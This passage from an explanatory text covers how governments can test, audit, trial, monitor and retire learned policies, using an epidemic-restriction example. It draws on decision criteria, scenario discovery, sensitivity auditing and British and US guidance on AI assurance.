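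The mean is just as sensitive to the 10 in the first column. The selection effect probably inflates that figure, because the learned policy was trained under those conditions. If the true gain is below about 8.3, the simple rule has the better mean. A threshold rule with one or two settings is much less prone to this kind of error.

The other two criteria also have weaknesses. An option's regret depends on which other options are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a very strict lockdown with gains of −20, −10, 0 and 20. Its largest regret is 30, so the ministry would not choose it. But adding it raises the simple rule's largest regret to 21 and current practice's to 20, so the ministry would now choose current practice.

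The worst case depends on whether the table lists outcomes or gains over current practice. A table of gains gives current practice a zero in every scenario by definition, even if thousands of people die under it. Suppose that, on the full index, current practice scores −20, −30, −80 and −60 in the four scenarios. Its worst result is −80, the learned policy's is −79 and the simple rule's is −77, so the simple rule now has the best worst case. A ministry that wants to avoid catastrophe should apply the worst-case criterion to outcomes, not gains. The mean and the regrets rank the options the same way on either scale.

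### Robust decision making

A committee that has to agree on the weights first may never get to discussing the options. Robust decision making starts with the options and turns to the weights afterwards. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its purpose as better decisions rather than better predictions. In this approach, a robust strategy does well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of plausible futures, though it may not be the best in any one of them.

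RAND, the American research organisation where the method began, describes it as a four-step cycle in its brief *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*. First, the people involved in the decision agree on goals, options and uncertainties. Analysts then simulate each option in many cases. Next, they search the results for the conditions that make an option fail. Finally, the group weighs the trade-offs. If the failures suggest a better option, the cycle starts again with that option included.

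Scenario discovery is the search for the conditions under which a policy fails. Analysts mark each run as a success or a failure, for example by whether the learned policy beat the simple rule. A common algorithm starts with a box that contains all the runs. It cuts a thin slice off one side, choosing the cut that most increases the share of failures among the remaining runs, and repeats this many times. The final box gives a short description of the failure conditions in terms of a few inputs.

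Suppose the learned policy loses to the simple rule in 300 of 2,000 runs, and the algorithm finds the box "compliance below 65% and an infection rate above 0.45 per day". If 240 of the 280 runs in the box are losses, the box contains 80% of all losses, and 86% of its runs are losses. A smaller box would have a higher share of losses among its runs but miss more of the total. The analysts should examine the 60 losses outside the box separately.

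The ministry can now discuss whether compliance has ever fallen below 65% while a virus was spreading that fast. Surveys and movement data from earlier epidemics are relevant, and people who have never seen the simulator can help answer the question.

In an early use of the approach, RAND researchers compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology. They assembled 1,611 sets of values for their simulator's 30 uncertain inputs. All of them reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000, but their predictions of emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten.

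The tax alone did a little better where climate damage was slight and new technologies spread easily, and the combination did better elsewhere. An algorithm then searched the inputs not yet examined for cases that would contradict this pattern and found none. But all 1,611 futures came from one simulator, so an error in its structure could affect every one of them.

A learned policy can also help analysts design a better option. If most of its advantage comes from acting a week earlier, a simple rule with a lower threshold may achieve much of the same gain, and the analysts can add that rule to the table. Trott and colleagues note that simple policies may be easier to explain and more robust, and that developers can build limits into training, such as a ban on frequent or drastic changes. They add that robustness is especially hard to guarantee for deep networks.

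### Auditing the assumptions

Scenario discovery can find failures only within the ranges and structures that the analysts entered. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues, 2012) proposes a wider check called sensitivity auditing, which covers how people chose the assumptions, what they left out and what they wanted the model for. The title comes from a character in an Italian novel who complains that a priest is using Latin to confuse him. Saltelli and colleagues think mathematical models are sometimes used the same way.

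Sensitivity auditing has seven rules. An auditor should look for rhetorical use of a model and for hidden assumptions, check whether anyone has understated the uncertainty to make the result look firm, find the sensitive assumptions before critics do, aim for transparency, ask whether the model addresses the right question, and vary all the assumptions together.

The worked example shows why the last rule matters. Weak compliance alone lowers the learned policy's gain over current practice by 6 points, and fast spread alone lowers it by 9. If these effects simply added up, the policy would do 5 points worse than current practice when both occur, but it does 15 points worse. A team that changed one assumption at a time could have reported that the policy beat current practice in every test. The problem grows with the number of assumptions. Ten settings with three values each have 59,049 combinations,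 and changing one setting at a time covers only 21 of them.

Assumptions can also enter before the modelling starts. A Dutch public health institute estimated that overhead power lines cause 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases of childhood leukaemia a year in the Netherlands. Reviewers later identified 35 assumptions behind the figure. Those that experts expected to matter most also had the weakest support, and several were hidden in numbers taken from other fields. The assumption at the top of the list was that power lines cause leukaemia at all, which the government had asked the institute to assume. Saltelli and colleagues recommend starting with assumptions like these, which have a strong influence but little evidence.

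The range of conditions chosen for testing can also be wrong, and testing within that range won't reveal the error. The safety model for a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in the United States combined 286 smaller models, and assumed that water seeped through the rock at 0.02 to 1 millimetre a year. Researchers later found chlorine from atmospheric bomb tests at the depth of the store, which implied a rate of about 3 metres a year.

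Saltelli and colleagues quote the economist Edward Leamer's test that a conclusion is sturdy only if the range of assumptions is wide enough to be credible and the resulting range of conclusions narrow enough to be useful. The pandemic study varied the effect of restrictions on infections by only 15% either way, which seems too narrow to meet the first condition. In the worked example, the claim that the learned policy beats current practice fails the second condition because the result ranges from a gain of 10 to a loss of 15. The claim that the simple rule stays within 4 points of the best option holds in all four scenarios.

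The audit should involve people outside the modelling team, including those the decision will affect. For example, a head teacher may know that a school cannot reopen at two days' notice, which would rule out much of what a policy that makes daily decisions had learned to do.

### Official guidance

Governments have procedures for checking models, though few were written for learned policies. In Britain, *The AQuA Book* (Government Analysis Function, 2025) divides the work among four roles. A commissioner asks for the analysis, an analyst carries it out, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checks were adequate. One person may fill several roles in a small project, but the analyst and the assurer must be different people.

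The amount of checking should match the risk. More is needed when the method is new, the analysis is complex or the effects on the public are large, and all three would be true of a learned policy for national restrictions. For models whose inner workings are hard to follow, including most AI systems, the guidance puts more weight on the design of the analysis and on having subject specialists examine the outputs. It also recommends automatic checks for unexpected behaviour.

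Analysts should keep a log of assumptions that records the effect and reliability of each one, who made it and who approved it. This would make a learned policy considerably easier to audit. But the guidance mainly governs the process and does not set how many scenarios a policy must pass, so a team could fill in every log and still test too narrow a range.

US federal agencies have somewhat firmer rules about when to stop using an AI system. A 2025 memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office, covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose use could have significant effects. Agencies must have a plan to discontinue such a system if it performs inadequately, until it meets the requirements, and must stop using it if they cannot properly reduce the risks. The required practices include testing before use, an impact assessment and continued monitoring.

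Such rules also depend on enforcement. FedScoop, a news site that covers government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by the 3 April 2026 deadline. Some had met the requirements, some still had work to finish, others had reclassified their systems, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely.

### From advice to a limited trial

In the first stage of use, officials record the policy's recommendations next to their own decisions but are not required to follow them. After a few months, they know whether the data arrive on time, whether the recommendations make sense to specialists, and whether the simulator correctly predicts the results of the measures actually in force.

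They do not learn what would have happened under recommendations that nobody followed, which can lead to large losses. Parikh and colleagues prove that if the effect of an untried action drifts steadily, the total loss from missing the change can grow with the square of the system's running time.

A limited trial can reveal such changes. The operator runs a randomised experiment on a sample of units, setting the rule for assigning actions in advance and capping the expected loss with a budget. However, this loss is calculated in the simulator, so the cap is only as reliable as the simulator's predictions.

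A small trial is better at detecting serious harm than at confirming a benefit. Suppose outcomes vary between regions with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the ministry wants an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a loss of 15 points takes about 16 regions per group, and detecting a gain of 10 takes about 36. Detecting the 4-point difference between the learned policy and the simple rule takes about 220. Infections that cross regional borders would raise these numbers, and some measures, such as an interest rate, cannot differ between regions.

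A trial also tests the policy only under the conditions that occur while it runs. If compliance is good and the virus spreads slowly that season, the trial will cover the conditions in the first column of the table but not those in the last, where the policy loses 15 points.

Under US rules, a pilot may be exempt from the full requirements if its scale and duration are limited, the agency's chief AI officer certifies it, people can opt in or out where possible, and the agency applies the minimum practices where practicable, according to Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*. People can easily opt out of a drug trial, but not of an epidemic policy that covers their town.

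### When to stop

Before extending the policy after a successful trial, the ministry should write down the conditions under which it will stop. The conditions that scenario discovery found are a good starting point. In the example, the ministry would measure compliance and the infection rate every week and return to current practice if compliance fell below 65% while the infection rate was above 0.45. Because deaths follow infections by several weeks, waiting for deaths to rise would be simpler but would delay the response.

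Stopping a failing policy early can change which option looks best. Suppose monitoring would limit the learned policy's loss in the worst scenario to 3 points instead of 15. The policy's mean would rise to 7.2 and its maximum regret would fall to 3, so it would beat the simple rule on both. If monitoring can only limit the loss to 5 points, the simple rule still has the smaller maximum regret. False alarms would reduce these benefits, because each one stops a working policy and loses some of its gain.

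Going back to the old rule does not undo harm already done. If infections are growing 33-fold in a week, as in the fastest invented epidemic in the first section, a ministry that reverts one week late faces 33 times as many infections as it would have a week earlier. Reverting also requires that the old system still works, and a hospital that has stopped training its staff in manual dosing cannot return to it immediately.

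A policy should have an expiry date even if it never triggers a stopping condition. The Government Analysis Function suggests setting a "sunset date", after which nobody should use a model without a fresh review, and reporting regularly to the commissioner on whether the model still behaves as expected. A new variant or a vaccine would be a reason to bring forward the date for an epidemic policy.

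### What a report to decision-makers should disclose

A report that gave only the learned policy's mean gain of 6.0 would be accurate, but its readers would not know that they were accepting a possible loss of 15. The table lists what readers need to know, with examples for the epidemic policy.

| What to disclose | Example |
|---|---|
| The options, including obvious ones that the team left out | Nobody tested payments to people who isolate |
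| What the reward counts, and who decided | How many weeks of closed schools equal one death |
| Which numbers rest on data and which on judgement | The infection rate comes from data, the effect of closures on compliance does not |
| How many policies the team trained and how it chose one | It trained 40 and retested the best one in new simulations |
| The results for every option in every scenario | The learned policy loses 15 points in one of them |
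| Where the advantage disappears, and how likely that is | Compliance below 65% with fast spread; evidence from two earlier epidemics |
| What stayed the same in every test | One variant, and no travel between regions |
| Who checked the work, and what they had no time to check | A university group checked the code but not the economic data |
| Limits on use | Valid until April, for this virus only; the chief medical officer can stop it |

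Salesforce, the company behind the AI Economist, disclosed much of this for its pandemic simulator. *Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design using the AI Economist* describes the "simulation card" that the company published, which lists the simulator's data, assumptions, limits and intended uses.

Before releasing the work, Salesforce also commissioned an outside assessment of its effects on human rights. The assessors warned that a simulation's "veneer of precision and objectivity" could lead people to act on its output without testing it, and that officials could adjust the settings until they got the answer they wanted. Salesforce responded by removing interactive controls from the public demonstration and asking people who wanted the code to state their purpose. These steps make misuse less convenient, but a government with its own programmers could build a similar simulator.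 Publishing every scenario and rejected version protects better against adjusted settings, because outsiders can then see what officials passed over.

Full publication is sometimes unwise. The British guidance allows departments to keep a model off their public lists if knowing about it might lead people to change their behaviour. A tax office could reasonably use this exception for a policy that selects returns to audit, but an independent reviewer should still see whatever the office withholds.

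### The cost of waiting

These tests take time, and the models governments already use are uncertain too. A ministry that rejects every policy with unproven assumptions will keep its current practice, which may never have passed such tests either. In a growing epidemic, a month of further analysis can lead to more deaths than a mediocre policy would. Demands for certainty can also be a tactic. Saltelli and colleagues cite the tobacco companies, which exaggerated the uncertainty about the harm from smoking. The ministry can help protect itself by stating in advance which test results would be good enough.

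The objection is a good reason to test current practice the same way as everything else, which the procedure does. But it doesn't show that a learned policy deserves the same trust as an older model with equally uncertain inputs. When experts compare three plans in a simulator, at most three can look better than they are because of its errors. Training compares an enormous number of policies, so the selection effect is likely to be much stronger.

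The expected loss from waiting also depends on what the ministry does in the meantime. It gives up 6 points per period of delay if it keeps current practice, but only 1.2 if it adopts the simple rule at once. Suppose a one-period trial would reveal which of the four scenarios is true, and that this scenario then persists. The ministry could then choose the best option for it, which would raise the expected gain from 6.0 to 7.7 points per period. If it had used the simple rule during the trial, the extra 1.7 points would make up for the 1.2 lost after one further period. Real trials reveal less, so they take longer to make up the loss, and if the decision applies only once, there may be no later period in which to use the result.

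If a wrong decision is easy to reverse, the ministry can accept weaker evidence and learn from the outcome. The British guidance also allows an urgent need to outweigh the risk of poor analysis, provided that the analysts state what they did not check. If a new virus were spreading fast, the ministry could introduce the threshold rule immediately and try the learned policy in some regions. It would need much stronger evidence before letting a learned policy decide which hospitals to close permanently.
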